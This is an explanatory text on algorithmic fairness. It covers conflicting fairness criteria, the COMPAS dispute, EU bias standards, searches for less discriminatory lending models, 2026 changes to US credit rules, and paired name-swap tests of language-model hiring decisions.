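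Equal error rates serve a different aim, which is to treat people alike if they behaved alike. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that if people without the outcome get higher scores in one group than in another, they have done nothing to warrant the higher scores. False positives probably matter most in a fraud model, where they put blameless claimants under investigation, but false negatives matter more in a tool that finds patients for extra care, because they leave sick people without help.

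Equal precision and calibration mainly help the people who use the output. If 70% of flags were correct in group A but 40% in group B, an investigator who noticed would have a reason to take group B's flags less seriously, and so to treat claimants differently because of their group. Calibration applies to every score but precision applies only to cases above the threshold, so a calibrated model can still have unequal precision. This can happen, for example, if one group's flagged members mostly score just above the threshold and the other's score far above it.

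### Why the criteria conflict

The false positive rates in the example differ because the base rates differ. To see why, take a group of N people with base rate p.

1. The group has pN people with the outcome, and the model correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N of them, where FNR is the false negative rate.
2. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones.
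3. The number of wrong flags is therefore p(1 − FNR)N × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
4. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

With a precision of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3, the false positive rate is 0.3 times the ratio of positive to negative cases. A base rate of 50% makes that ratio 1, so the false positive rate is 30%. A base rate of 20% makes it 0.25, so the false positive rate is 7.5%. Retraining cannot change either result unless precision or the false negative rate also changes.

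The agency could require equal false positive rates and let either precision or the false negative rate differ between the groups. If it kept the false negative rates equal and raised group B's false positive rate to 30%, the model would wrongly flag 24 people in that group and correctly flag 14, so precision for group B would drop to 37%. If the agency instead kept precision at 70% and lowered group A's false positive rate to 7.5%, the model would miss 82.5% of group A's overpayments.

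Chouldechova used this formula to show that when base rates differ, a tool with equal precision cannot also have equal error rates of both kinds unless it never flags anybody wrongly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, which doesn't depend on a threshold. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who don't. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

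The reasoning is short. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, which gives p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y).

If x is 0.3 and y is 0.6, for example, p must be 3/7, or about 43%. Each pair of averages fits only one base rate, so two groups with different base rates can't share the same pair. The exception is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

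Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal. The result applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgment, so an agency can't avoid the conflict by going back to caseworkers.

Equal selection rates also conflict with accurate selection. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, imagines an employer with 100 applicants from each of two groups, 50 of them qualified in the first group and 20 in the second. Recommending 30 from each group, for example, would include at least 10 unqualified applicants from the second and leave out at least 20 qualified applicants from the first. Whether that is a fault depends partly on why the groups differ and whether the employer trusts its records of who is qualified.

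### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known because ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, tested the tool with different criteria. COMPAS rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica used records from Broward County, Florida, and counted a score of 5 or more as higher-risk. Northpointe replied with its own analysis.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
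|---|---|---|
| Base rate: reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| ProPublica: wrongly rated higher-risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| ProPublica: wrongly rated low-risk, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Northpointe: reoffended, among those rated higher-risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because its mistakes hurt Black defendants more, while Northpointe concluded that it was fair because a higher-risk rating meant much the same for both groups. Other researchers defended it on grounds of calibration. They disagreed about which criterion to use, but their figures are consistent. Putting the base rates, precision and false negative rates into the formula gives false positive rates of about 44% and 23%, very close to what ProPublica reported.

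The formula also shows how much of the gap comes from the base rates. The first factor, p / (1 − p), is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would therefore be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. Some of the gap, though not necessarily all of it, was unavoidable for a tool with equal precision.

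Some critics of ProPublica's cut-off thought only scores above 7 should count as high-risk. Chouldechova found a substantial gap in error rates at that cut-off too. She added that such a high cut-off makes little sense if missing a reoffender is worse than wrongly flagging somebody, and estimates put it at 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad.

Her paper also connects error rates to harm. If a high-risk rating increases a penalty by a fixed amount, the average difference in penalty between two groups of defendants is that amount times the difference in their chances of getting one. If the rating added 30 days in jail, then by ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend an average of 30 × (0.449 − 0.235), or 6.4, more days there than white defendants who would not reoffend. If the rating led to job training instead, the same Black defendants would get more help on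 average. An assessor can't choose a criterion sensibly without knowing what happens to the people the system flags.

Both sides also relied on arrest records, which uneven policing may distort. This weakens Northpointe's defence, because scores that predict arrests equally precisely across groups may not predict crime equally precisely. ProPublica's error rates may be wrong for the same reason.

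### Building a criterion into the system

An organisation can measure a fairness criterion and reject models that fail it. It can also design the system to meet the criterion, and there are four common ways to do this.

Developers can change the training loss, the quantity that a model minimises as it learns. For equal false positive rates, they would minimise

average prediction error + λ × |FPR(A) − FPR(B)|,

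where λ sets how much accuracy they will give up for a smaller gap. They usually have to try several values, and none guarantees a particular gap. Training methods also work badly with a rate that jumps whenever a claim crosses the threshold. Developers therefore tend to use a smoother substitute, such as the average score of people without the outcome, and the substitute can be equal while the flags still differ.

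A constraint sets the limit directly. For example, training can minimise prediction error subject to |FPR(A) − FPR(B)| ≤ 2 percentage points. This is easier to explain to a regulator than a value of λ. But a model can meet the limit on its training data and break it on new claims, especially if one group is small. Some methods meet the limit by choosing at random between several models, so two identical claims can get different results.

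Reweighting changes the data and leaves the learning method alone. One scheme gives each case the weight

P(G) × P(Y) / P(G, Y),

which is how common the combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. In the example, each group is half of the data and 35% of all claims have an overpayment. A group A claim with an overpayment gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.25 = 0.7, and a group B claim with one gets 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.1 = 1.75. After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 35%. This is useful if the recorded difference is an artefact of biased labels. If the difference is real, the model learns false base rates and its scores lose their calibration. Nor does the scheme control the error rates directly, and it makes the model depend more heavily on group B's few overpayments.

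Group thresholds leave the model unchanged but flag claims above a different score in each group. They are easy to apply to a purchased product, but the agency has to know each person's group when it makes the decision. In the example, every flagged claim has a score of 70%, so the agency could lower group A's false positive rate to 7.5% only by investigating a random quarter of the group's flagged claims. It would then find about 9 of group A's overpayments instead of 35. A score of 70% would always lead to an investigation in group B, but only a quarter of the time in group A.

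The agency could also raise group B's false positive rate to 30% by opening about 19 more files on group B claimants whose score is only 7.5%. About 18 of these people would have received the correct amount. The false positive rates would then be equal, but nobody in group A would be better off.

*Levelling down* means reaching equality by making one group worse off. Any of the four methods can cause it, because a criterion that measures only the gap counts it as a success. An organisation can guard against it by setting a maximum error rate for every group, or by rejecting any change that raises a group's error rate without helping another. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative in which developers try to improve results for whichever group fares worst instead of aiming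 for equality. Developers can sometimes avoid the trade-off by searching for an equally accurate model with smaller gaps, which the next section covers.

Group thresholds raise a legal objection because they make a protected characteristic part of the decision about each person. Since 1991, US law has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores for employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In the EU and the UK, treating somebody less favourably because of a protected characteristic is generally direct discrimination, which the law allows only in limited circumstances. The other three methods are easier to defend because they can use group membership during training without using it to score individuals, though how far the law permits them is less settled.

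A single threshold can treat people less equally than separate thresholds would. In the health-cost tool described earlier, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so a lower threshold for Black patients would have treated equally sick people more alike. Changing what the tool predicted achieved much of the same effect without setting thresholds by race.

### The draft European standard

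The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but it doesn't specify which fairness criterion to use. European standards bodies are writing standards to fill in the details. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a provider can follow it to demonstrate compliance. The first standard for the Act, on quality management, was cited there on 14 October 2026.

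The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), drafters reviewed it at a three-day workshop in Delft in January and aimed to send it to the European Commission by 15 June. It opened for public comment in October. It follows *ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024* (2024), a specification for treating unwanted bias that CEN-CENELEC approved for provisional use.

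Napolitano describes what the draft requires. The provider must:

1. identify the groups at risk, starting from the categories in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, ethnic origin, disability and age;
2. choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice;
3. fix the tolerances for error before testing;
4. test the data and the system's output;
5. record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

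The draft acknowledges that a provider cannot optimise every metric at once. It recommends testing real-world outcomes but doesn't require it.

For the benefit agency's model, the provider might name disabled claimants as a group at risk. It might choose to measure the false positive rate, because an investigation is distressing for someone who has done nothing wrong. It might then decide that the rate for disabled claimants may exceed the rate for others by at most 2 percentage points.

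Fixing the tolerance first prevents the provider from choosing a limit to fit the results. The draft also requires the provider to show through testing that the system is acceptable. One way to apply this is to require the whole margin of error to lie within the tolerance. Suppose the measured rates are 11% for disabled claimants and 10% for others. With 1,000 correctly paid claimants in each group, the gap is 1 point with a margin of 2.7 points. The true gap could be as large as 3.7 points, so the system fails. With 10,000 in each group, the margin is about 0.9 points and the system passes. A small test therefore counts against the provider, whereas it would help the provider if "no significant difference" were enough to pass.

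The provider still chooses the metric and the tolerance. Someone has to, because the criteria conflict, and a written justification is better than an unstated preference. But a provider could set a tolerance of 10 points, or choose equal precision for a system whose false positives fall mainly on one group. *Standardised bias?*, an analysis of the role of European standards bodies, calls bias and fairness highly contested concepts even in technical fields, which helps explain why the drafters might leave the choice open.

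Napolitano's main complaint is that people affected by the system have no right to know in advance which fairness objective the provider chose, what biases it found or what it considers acceptable. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. Most high-risk systems in employment, credit, education and welfare also need no external audit before release. Women made up only 6% of the French audience for Facebook's mechanic job advertisements, and this skew came to light only because Global Witness investigated. Meta argued that its system is meant to reach the people most interested, which amounts to choosing accurate prediction of interest over equal selection.

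The wording of the project's scope may leave another gap. *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, includes in the scope bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A provider might argue that a difference its specification calls for is not unwanted. The final text should make clear that a specification cannot excuse unlawful discrimination.

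The drafting process has also drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness in how these standards are developed. Her inquiry led to a published reply from the European Commission (2026) and ended in November without a finding of maladministration.

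### When a gap does not show an unfair model

A provider may find a gap between groups that exceeds its tolerance on the chosen metric. Pfohl and colleagues argue that such a gap often does not mean the model is worse for one group, even with plenty of representative data and accurate labels.

The best possible model gives each person the true probability of the outcome, given everything in their file. The benefit model at the start of this section, which gives 30 wrong results per 100 claims in group A and 12 per 100 in group B, could be such a model. If its scores are the true probabilities, the difference arises because half of group A's claims have a 30% chance of overpayment, while most of group B's have a 7.5% chance. Claims with a 30% chance are harder to get right than claims with a 7.5% chance, whichever group they come from.

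The researchers use causal diagrams, which show what influences what, to work out when such gaps will appear. They distinguish four simple ways groups can differ. The last column of the table gives the comparison in which the gap should disappear if the model predicts as well as it can.

| Type of difference | What differs between the groups | Example | Compare people with the same |
|---|---|---|---|
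| Covariate shift | The features, though the same features mean the same risk | One group has more claimants with irregular income | features |
| Outcome shift | The risk among people with the same features | An unrecorded factor, such as bad advice from one office, affects one group more | score, if the model is the best possible for each group |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is, though people with it look alike in both groups | A disease is more common in one group but has the same symptoms | outcome, if the model does not use group membership |
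| Presentation shift | How the outcome appears in the features | A disease is equally common in women and men but has different symptoms | score, if the model is the best possible for each group |

The best possible model doesn't guarantee equal performance in any of these situations. It guarantees equal error rates only under label shift, and then only if it doesn't use group membership. Under outcome, label or presentation shift, adding group membership as a feature should improve the predictions, so a developer who demands equal error rates might reject the more accurate model. A model that uses group membership and predicts as well as possible for each group will always be calibrated for each group, at least on data like its training data.

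To find out how much of a gap comes from such differences, Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison. The assessor chooses a characteristic V that might account for the gap, and calculates the model's performance for the whole population after weighting each person by

P(G = g | V),

the probability that somebody with that value of V belongs to group g. This gives the population the same mix of V as the group. The assessor then subtracts the weighted result from the group's actual result. If the difference is close to zero, V accounts for the gap.

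For example, suppose the model is wrong about 30% of claims with irregular income and 10% of claims with steady income, whoever makes them. Irregular income appears in 60% of claims from disabled people and 20% of all claims. The error rate is then 22% for disabled claimants and 14% overall. If the assessor reweights all claims so that 60% have irregular income, the overall rate rises to 22% and the gap disappears. If a gap of several percentage points remained, the assessor would look for a cause specific to disabled claimants, such as a question on the form that means something different for them.

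The researchers tried this on US census survey data, grouping people by race and ethnicity. When the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, differences in people's features accounted for much of the performance gaps between groups, and adding race or ethnicity as an input improved predictions only slightly. When it predicted whether a person had public health insurance, the features generally did not account for the gaps, and adding race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. Performance gaps can therefore have different explanations in different tasks, even when the data come from the same survey.

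Under covariate shift, a very poor model that doesn't use group membership will pass the comparison by features, just as the best possible model will. This is a serious weakness, since the comparison doesn't show whether a model's many errors on irregular incomes come from inherent unpredictability or from the developers having too few examples. Learning curves and a more flexible model, as described earlier, can help to separate these causes. Comparing people with the same score has a similar weakness, since a poor model can be calibrated.

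Selection can also make even the best possible model for the data misleading in the wider population, if a case's chance of entering the data depends on the outcome as well as on the person's features or group. The benefit agency has this problem if investigators open more files on foreign-born claimants and also tend to choose the claims that do contain overpayments. It then cannot rely on ordinary results by group or on the controlled comparison unless it knows or assumes something about how investigators chose claims.

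Pfohl and colleagues also assume that fairness requires predicting as accurately as possible for each group, and they warn against taking this for granted. In the example, irregular income accounts for the whole gap, but disabled claimants still face more errors than others. The agency could ask for monthly income instead of a yearly figure, or have a caseworker check those claims before anyone stops a payment.

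## Searching for an equally accurate model with smaller group gaps

Developers can sometimes shrink a gap between groups with little or no loss of accuracy by training more models and choosing a different one. This is possible because many models can predict an outcome about equally well but make mistakes on different people, which is called *model multiplicity*.

Chance plays a large part in training because developers draw a random sample of cases, and many methods also use a random starting number, the seed. Suppose a lender's model classifies 85 of every 100 applicants correctly, and retraining with a new seed produces another model that also gets 85 right. If both models make the same 13 mistakes and each makes 2 of its own, they disagree on 4 applicants. If they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 30. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*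 (2026) concludes that the overlap in mistakes matters more than the number of good models, and that disagreement may be far milder than worst-case calculations suggest.

The lender in this invented example has trained four alternatives to its current model.

| Model | What the developers changed | Accuracy | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
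| 1 (current) | – | 85.0% | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| 2 | New seed | 85.1% | 61% | 45% | 0.74 |
| 3 | Left out time at current address | 84.8% | 59% | 50% | 0.85 |
| 4 | Added a penalty for the gap to the training loss | 84.2% | 57% | 52% | 0.91 |
| 5 | Used only income and past defaults | 81.0% | 55% | 53% | 0.96 |

Model 2 is better than the current model on both measures. Model 3 loses 0.2 points of accuracy, approves 8 more of every 100 people in group B, and meets the four-fifths threshold. Whether the lender should consider model 4 depends on how much accuracy it is prepared to lose.

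### The legal origin of the search

The search comes from US disparate impact doctrine. *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) concerned a power company that required a high-school diploma and test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white workers, and the company couldn't show that they were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that such requirements can be unlawful even if the employer did not mean to discriminate.

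Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe how a case proceeds:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice affects a protected group disproportionately, for example that a lender approves fewer women than men.
2. The lender can reply that the practice serves a legitimate business need, for example that its score predicts default reasonably well.
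3. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a *less discriminatory alternative*, a practice that would serve the same need as well with a smaller disparity.

A rejected applicant would struggle to build an alternative credit model. The lender has the data and trains many candidate models anyway. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the lender should have to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models itself.

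### Running the search

A developer can carry out the search in six steps.

1. Set the accuracy floor, the lowest accuracy the business can accept, before looking at any group gaps. In the example, a floor of 84.5% admits models 1 to 3, and a floor of 84% also admits model 4.
2. Divide the data into three parts, for training models, comparing them and testing the final choice.
3. Train many candidates. Vary the seed, the training sample, the features, the model's settings and the training objective.
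4. Plot each candidate's accuracy against its group gap, using the comparison data. Discard those below the floor, and any candidate that another one beats on one measure and at least equals on the other.
5. Choose from what remains, normally the candidate with the smallest gap. Check it for levelling down.
6. Measure the chosen model's accuracy and gap once more on the test data, which must have played no part in the choice.

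The last step matters because the search can overfit. Suppose a developer trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 8 points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The smallest measured gap will be about 5.5 points on average, so the developer will seem to have removed almost a third of the gap even though the true gap is unchanged. Testing the selected model on fresh data will show a gap of about 8 points.

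A model that meets a lender's accuracy floor may still be inaccurate for applicants unlike past borrowers, because the lender has repayment data only for people it approved (the selective labels problem). The search also doesn't change the prediction target, so it can't fix a bad one, such as health costs used as a proxy for health needs.

### What searches have found

Laufer and colleagues tested the simplest kind of search, in which developers only change the seed or resample the training data. They used two public datasets, predicting whether a person earns over $50,000 with Adult, which is drawn from the US census, and creditworthiness with German Credit. For each method, they trained 10,000 models, drew 100 of them, picked the one with the smallest gap on the comparison data and measured its gap on test data. They repeated the draw 2,000 times.

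The table compares the results for Adult with the average of the 100 models. Utility here is a score with a maximum of 1 that rewards correct positive predictions and penalises wrong ones.

| Type of model | What varied | Change in selection gap | Change in utility | How often the chosen model had the smallest gap on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | −0.011 | 73% |
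| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest | Seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 points | +0.012 | 37% |

All four searches reduced the gap reliably. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, also became slightly more useful, while logistic regression became less useful. But most of the reductions were small, and the largest came from the decision tree, which started out less useful than the random forest.

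On German Credit, a much smaller dataset with a tiny initial gap, none of the searches had a reliable effect. The chosen model had the smallest gap on the test data between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time. Picking one of the 100 models at random would succeed 1% of the time, so the comparison data gave the developers almost no guidance.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, ran a larger search, training about 4 million models on the Adult dataset, census employment data and US mortgage records. The difference between the largest and smallest selection gap was often about 20 percentage points, while accuracy typically varied by less than 5 points. In most cases, the model with the smallest gap was therefore almost as accurate as the most accurate one. The main exception was the random forest on mortgage data, where choosing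 the model with the smallest gap could lower accuracy by about 5 points.

A lender shouldn't expect to narrow a gap by 20 points. That figure compares the extremes among a huge number of models, which the researchers trained on 45 different samples of 3,000 people, and a lender has only one dataset. Lenders also often have hundreds of thousands of records or more, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on that much data to differ less. Their results suggest that training additional models helps most at first. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the expected gap by only hundredths of a percentage point, and in several tests fewer than 10 were enough.

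Laufer and colleagues describe another way to search, developed by Talia Gillis and colleagues for linear models, which add up points for each feature. It uses exact optimisation to look for the smallest gap on a given dataset while limiting the false positive and false negative rates. This finds better candidates than changing the seed would, but the result still needs confirming on fresh data.

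### What the mathematics rules out

A lender may object that the gap is unavoidable because people in one group repay more often. Laufer and colleagues show that this defence rarely works. They define a model's utility as

U = TPR − λ · FPR,

where TPR is the share of applicants who would repay that the model approves, FPR is the share of those who would default that it approves, and λ says how much bad loans count. If group 1 has the higher repayment rate, a rule with no gap and at least the same utility exists whenever the current model's utility is no higher than

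U* = 1 − min(n₁ / n₊, λn₂ / n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of applicants who would and would not repay, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the groups' repayment rates.

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 in group 1 and 700 in group 2 would repay, and λ is 1. A perfect model approves exactly these people, so its utility is 1 and its gap is 10 points. Closing the gap with the least loss of utility means refusing 100 of the 1,500 applicants who would repay, all from group 1, which lowers utility by 100 / 1,500 to 0.933. Any model with a utility of 0.933 or less therefore has an alternative that is at least as useful and has no gap. A realistic model might approve 80% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't, for a utility of 0.5, well below 0.933.

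The theorem doesn't help a lender find that alternative, because it assumes a rule that can use knowledge of who will repay, and a lender has only the features in its files. It refutes the claim that different repayment rates alone make a gap unavoidable, but a particular lender may still be unable to build anything better.

Laufer and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a better alternative exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. However, a lender with full information about the population can get as close as it likes to the smallest possible gap in reasonable time. If the law ignores trivial improvements, computational difficulty is therefore a weak justification for failing to find a better model.

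### Judging a search afterwards

Almost anyone can beat a model on data that already exist. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the lender's old data and everybody in its new data, so it has perfect accuracy on the old data and no group gap on the new. No court would accept such a rule, but a very flexible model can memorise cases in much the same way without it being obvious. They conclude that measured results can't settle whether a model is a less discriminatory alternative. A court has to ask whether it can reasonably expect the model to do as well on future applicants, and trust a simple model more readily than a complicated one.

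Hindsight is another problem. Suppose two models looked equally good before release and the lender chose the one that later had the larger gap. A plaintiff with the later data can present the other model as an obvious alternative. Laufer and colleagues would judge the lender's past conduct on the data it had at the time, but use all the data to decide which model it should use from now on. This seems fair to the lender, though it offers little to applicants whom the chosen model turned down.

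For the same reason, courts should be careful about penalising a lender for rejecting a model that later looks better. In the random forest tests on Adult, a developer who correctly followed the procedure discarded the best of the 100 models about two times in three. If courts treated every discarded model as evidence of discrimination, the safest policy for a lender would be not to search.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* presents a formal test of the hypothesis that no less discriminatory alternative exists. An alternative must be at least as accurate for each group separately, which rules out narrowing the gap by making the model less accurate for one group. If the test doesn't reject the hypothesis, the lender may have a good model or too little data to detect an alternative.

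### How hard to look

There is always another model to try. Hays and colleagues quote a financial-services blog that complains that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". They answer with a stopping rule. Let c be the cost of training one more model and b the value of reducing the gap by one unit. The developer should continue as long as

b × (expected reduction in the gap from one more model) > c.

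Nobody knows how much training another model will reduce the gap, but developers can calculate an upper limit on the expected reduction from the models trained so far. A simplified version uses the same rule of thumb as a test that finds no errors. After t models, the chance that the next one will beat the best so far is probably no more than about 3/t, and the improvement cannot be larger than the remaining gap. With 60 models and a best gap of 4 points, the expected gain is at most 3/60 × 4, or 0.2 points. The researchers' own limit is somewhat higher because it must hold for a developer who checks after every model. In their tests, developers using this limit would generally train tens of models more than necessary, and the limit performed worse with logistic regression and with the mortgage data.

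An outsider can also use the rule to infer how much a lender valued reducing the gap from when it stopped training new models. Training one of the small models in these experiments cost about $0.00004, so a lender with similar costs that stopped after five models, with a large gap remaining, would evidently have placed very little value on reducing it. But the rule covers only one way of generating models. A lender that only changes the random seed will not find out whether leaving out a feature would have closed the gap.

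### How much accuracy to give up

The law is unclear on how effective an alternative must be and how much extra cost a firm must accept. Black and colleagues report that some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while the federal employment regulator has suggested "comparably effective". Courts have also accepted that an alternative may involve some administrative cost. The US housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that some additional cost does not rule out an alternative.

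According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), few lenders apply rigid rules, but some accept an alternative model if its performance is within one or two percentage points of the original's, if it lies within the original's margin of error, or if it still beats the lender's previous model. Under the margin-of-error convention, a lender that tests on fewer cases can give up more accuracy. At an accuracy of 85%, the margin is about 0.7 points with 10,000 test cases and 2.2 points with 1,000.

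*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on interviews with people who do this work, found that some other lenders allow "zero performance drop", which participants said got in the way of preventing discrimination. Model 3 in the example would fail that rule by 0.2 points, a difference that could easily arise by chance in a test of ordinary size. One participant said that many institutions mainly want "a credible performance" of a search to satisfy the regulator. Firms responded differently to vague rules. Some participants described searching very widely, while others said their teams mostly wrote justifications for the disparities that remained.

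### Whether the search is itself unequal treatment

A developer who compares gaps has to know or estimate applicants' race or sex. Critics see this as discrimination in its own right. The Mortgage Bankers Association, for example, argues in a lawsuit that a New Jersey rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

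The strength of the objection depends on when the developer uses group data. In the searches that Laufer and colleagues tested, neither training nor the finished model explicitly used group membership. The developer used it only to choose among models that each apply one rule to everybody, which is very different from setting a lower threshold for one group. Penalizing the gap during training is harder to classify, because group membership then shapes the model directly.

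The timing of the search may also matter. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates had scored well enough. The candidates had already taken the exam, and some had earned a promotion. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A search before release looks more like designing the exam than discarding its results, which is a good reason to search early. But the case concerned employment, and a court could see the choice between credit models differently.

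### The 2026 change to US credit rules

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and from 1977 the regulation that implements it recognised an "effects test" based on *Griggs*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, removed that test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule in effect since 21 July 2026. Under the rule, the Act carries no disparate-impact liability. Hays and colleagues note that three years earlier the CFPB had called on lenders to search for less discriminatory models.

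The CFPB argues that the Act's text contains no language about effects, unlike other laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed claims based on effects. Opponents can point to a 1976 Senate report, which says that courts and agencies are free to look at the effects of a lender's practices and names *Griggs* as a guide. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this Act allows such claims.

Lenders remain liable for intentional discrimination, and the change doesn't affect other federal statutes. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (on employment), the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and, since 2015, the Fair Housing Act. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, so the new rule matters most for other credit, such as car loans, credit cards and business loans. In 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to avoid using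 disparate-impact liability as far as possible, which leaves enforcement largely to private plaintiffs and states.

Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026 saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending, according to Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. New Jersey's disparate-impact rule took effect in late 2025, and the mortgage bankers' lawyers call it the most expansive in the country, as Lee (2026) reports in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*. *Algorithmic UDAP* describes another possible route, through laws against unfair business practices. These laws require weighing the injury to consumers against the benefits, which could include asking whether a less harmful model was available.

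Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and a community group filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. BLDS, which does statistical analyses for lenders and others, and the software developer SolasAI joined them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the regulator. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit, in Massachusetts, on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

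## Decision systems built on general-purpose language models

An organisation can also skip training and give a ready-made language model written instructions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) instruct the model to act as an HR manager, read a job posting and a candidate's profile, and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

That instruction doesn't define a good candidate. Similarly, the benefit agency could paste in a claim and ask for a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Nobody chose a target for this task, and the agency can't search the provider's training data to find out what the model associates with suspicion. The instruction text acts as the objective. Replacing "suspicious" with "likely to contain an error" changes that objective, and nobody can calculate beforehand how the scores will change.

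The agency therefore can't use several of the earlier checks. It can't trace the labels or fit a learning curve for each group, and it usually can't edit the model the way Amazon edited its recruitment tool. It can still compare error rates between groups if it has past cases with reliable outcomes. It can also run a paired test, which doesn't need outcomes.

### The paired test, step by step

A deployer can test a language model with a method adapted from field experiments on employers, by varying the names on fictitious résumés and comparing the model's responses. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with typically white names received 50% more callbacks from employers than those with typically Black names.

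1. Take realistic cases, preferably from the organisation's own files, and remove the real names.
2. Make two versions of each case that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the name. Long documents contain other clues, so Isley and colleagues, for example, also changed pronouns, titles and words such as "daughter". Leave out cases where the change makes no sense, such as a pregnant man.
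3. Run each version separately through the complete system, with the instructions, answer format and settings planned for real use.
4. Compare the scores and decisions within each pair.
5. Run some unchanged cases twice to see how often the answer changes by itself.
6. Change something that should matter, such as a required qualification, and check that the answer responds.
7. Repeat the test with other wordings, other signals and every model version the organisation might use.

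Isley and colleagues define the bias in such a test as the expected difference between the two versions. On n cases, the estimate is the average paired difference:

D = (1/n) × Σ [h(xᵢ, A) − h(xᵢ, B)]

Here h is the system's output, and (xᵢ, A) and (xᵢ, B) are case i with a signal of group A and group B, respectively. For yes-or-no decisions, this simplifies to D = (b − c) / n, where b is the number of pairs in which only version A gets a yes and c is the number in which only version B does.

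Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs through GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model. Only the white-named candidate got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named one in 443, so D = 510 / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain the gap, they used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs with different decisions:

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

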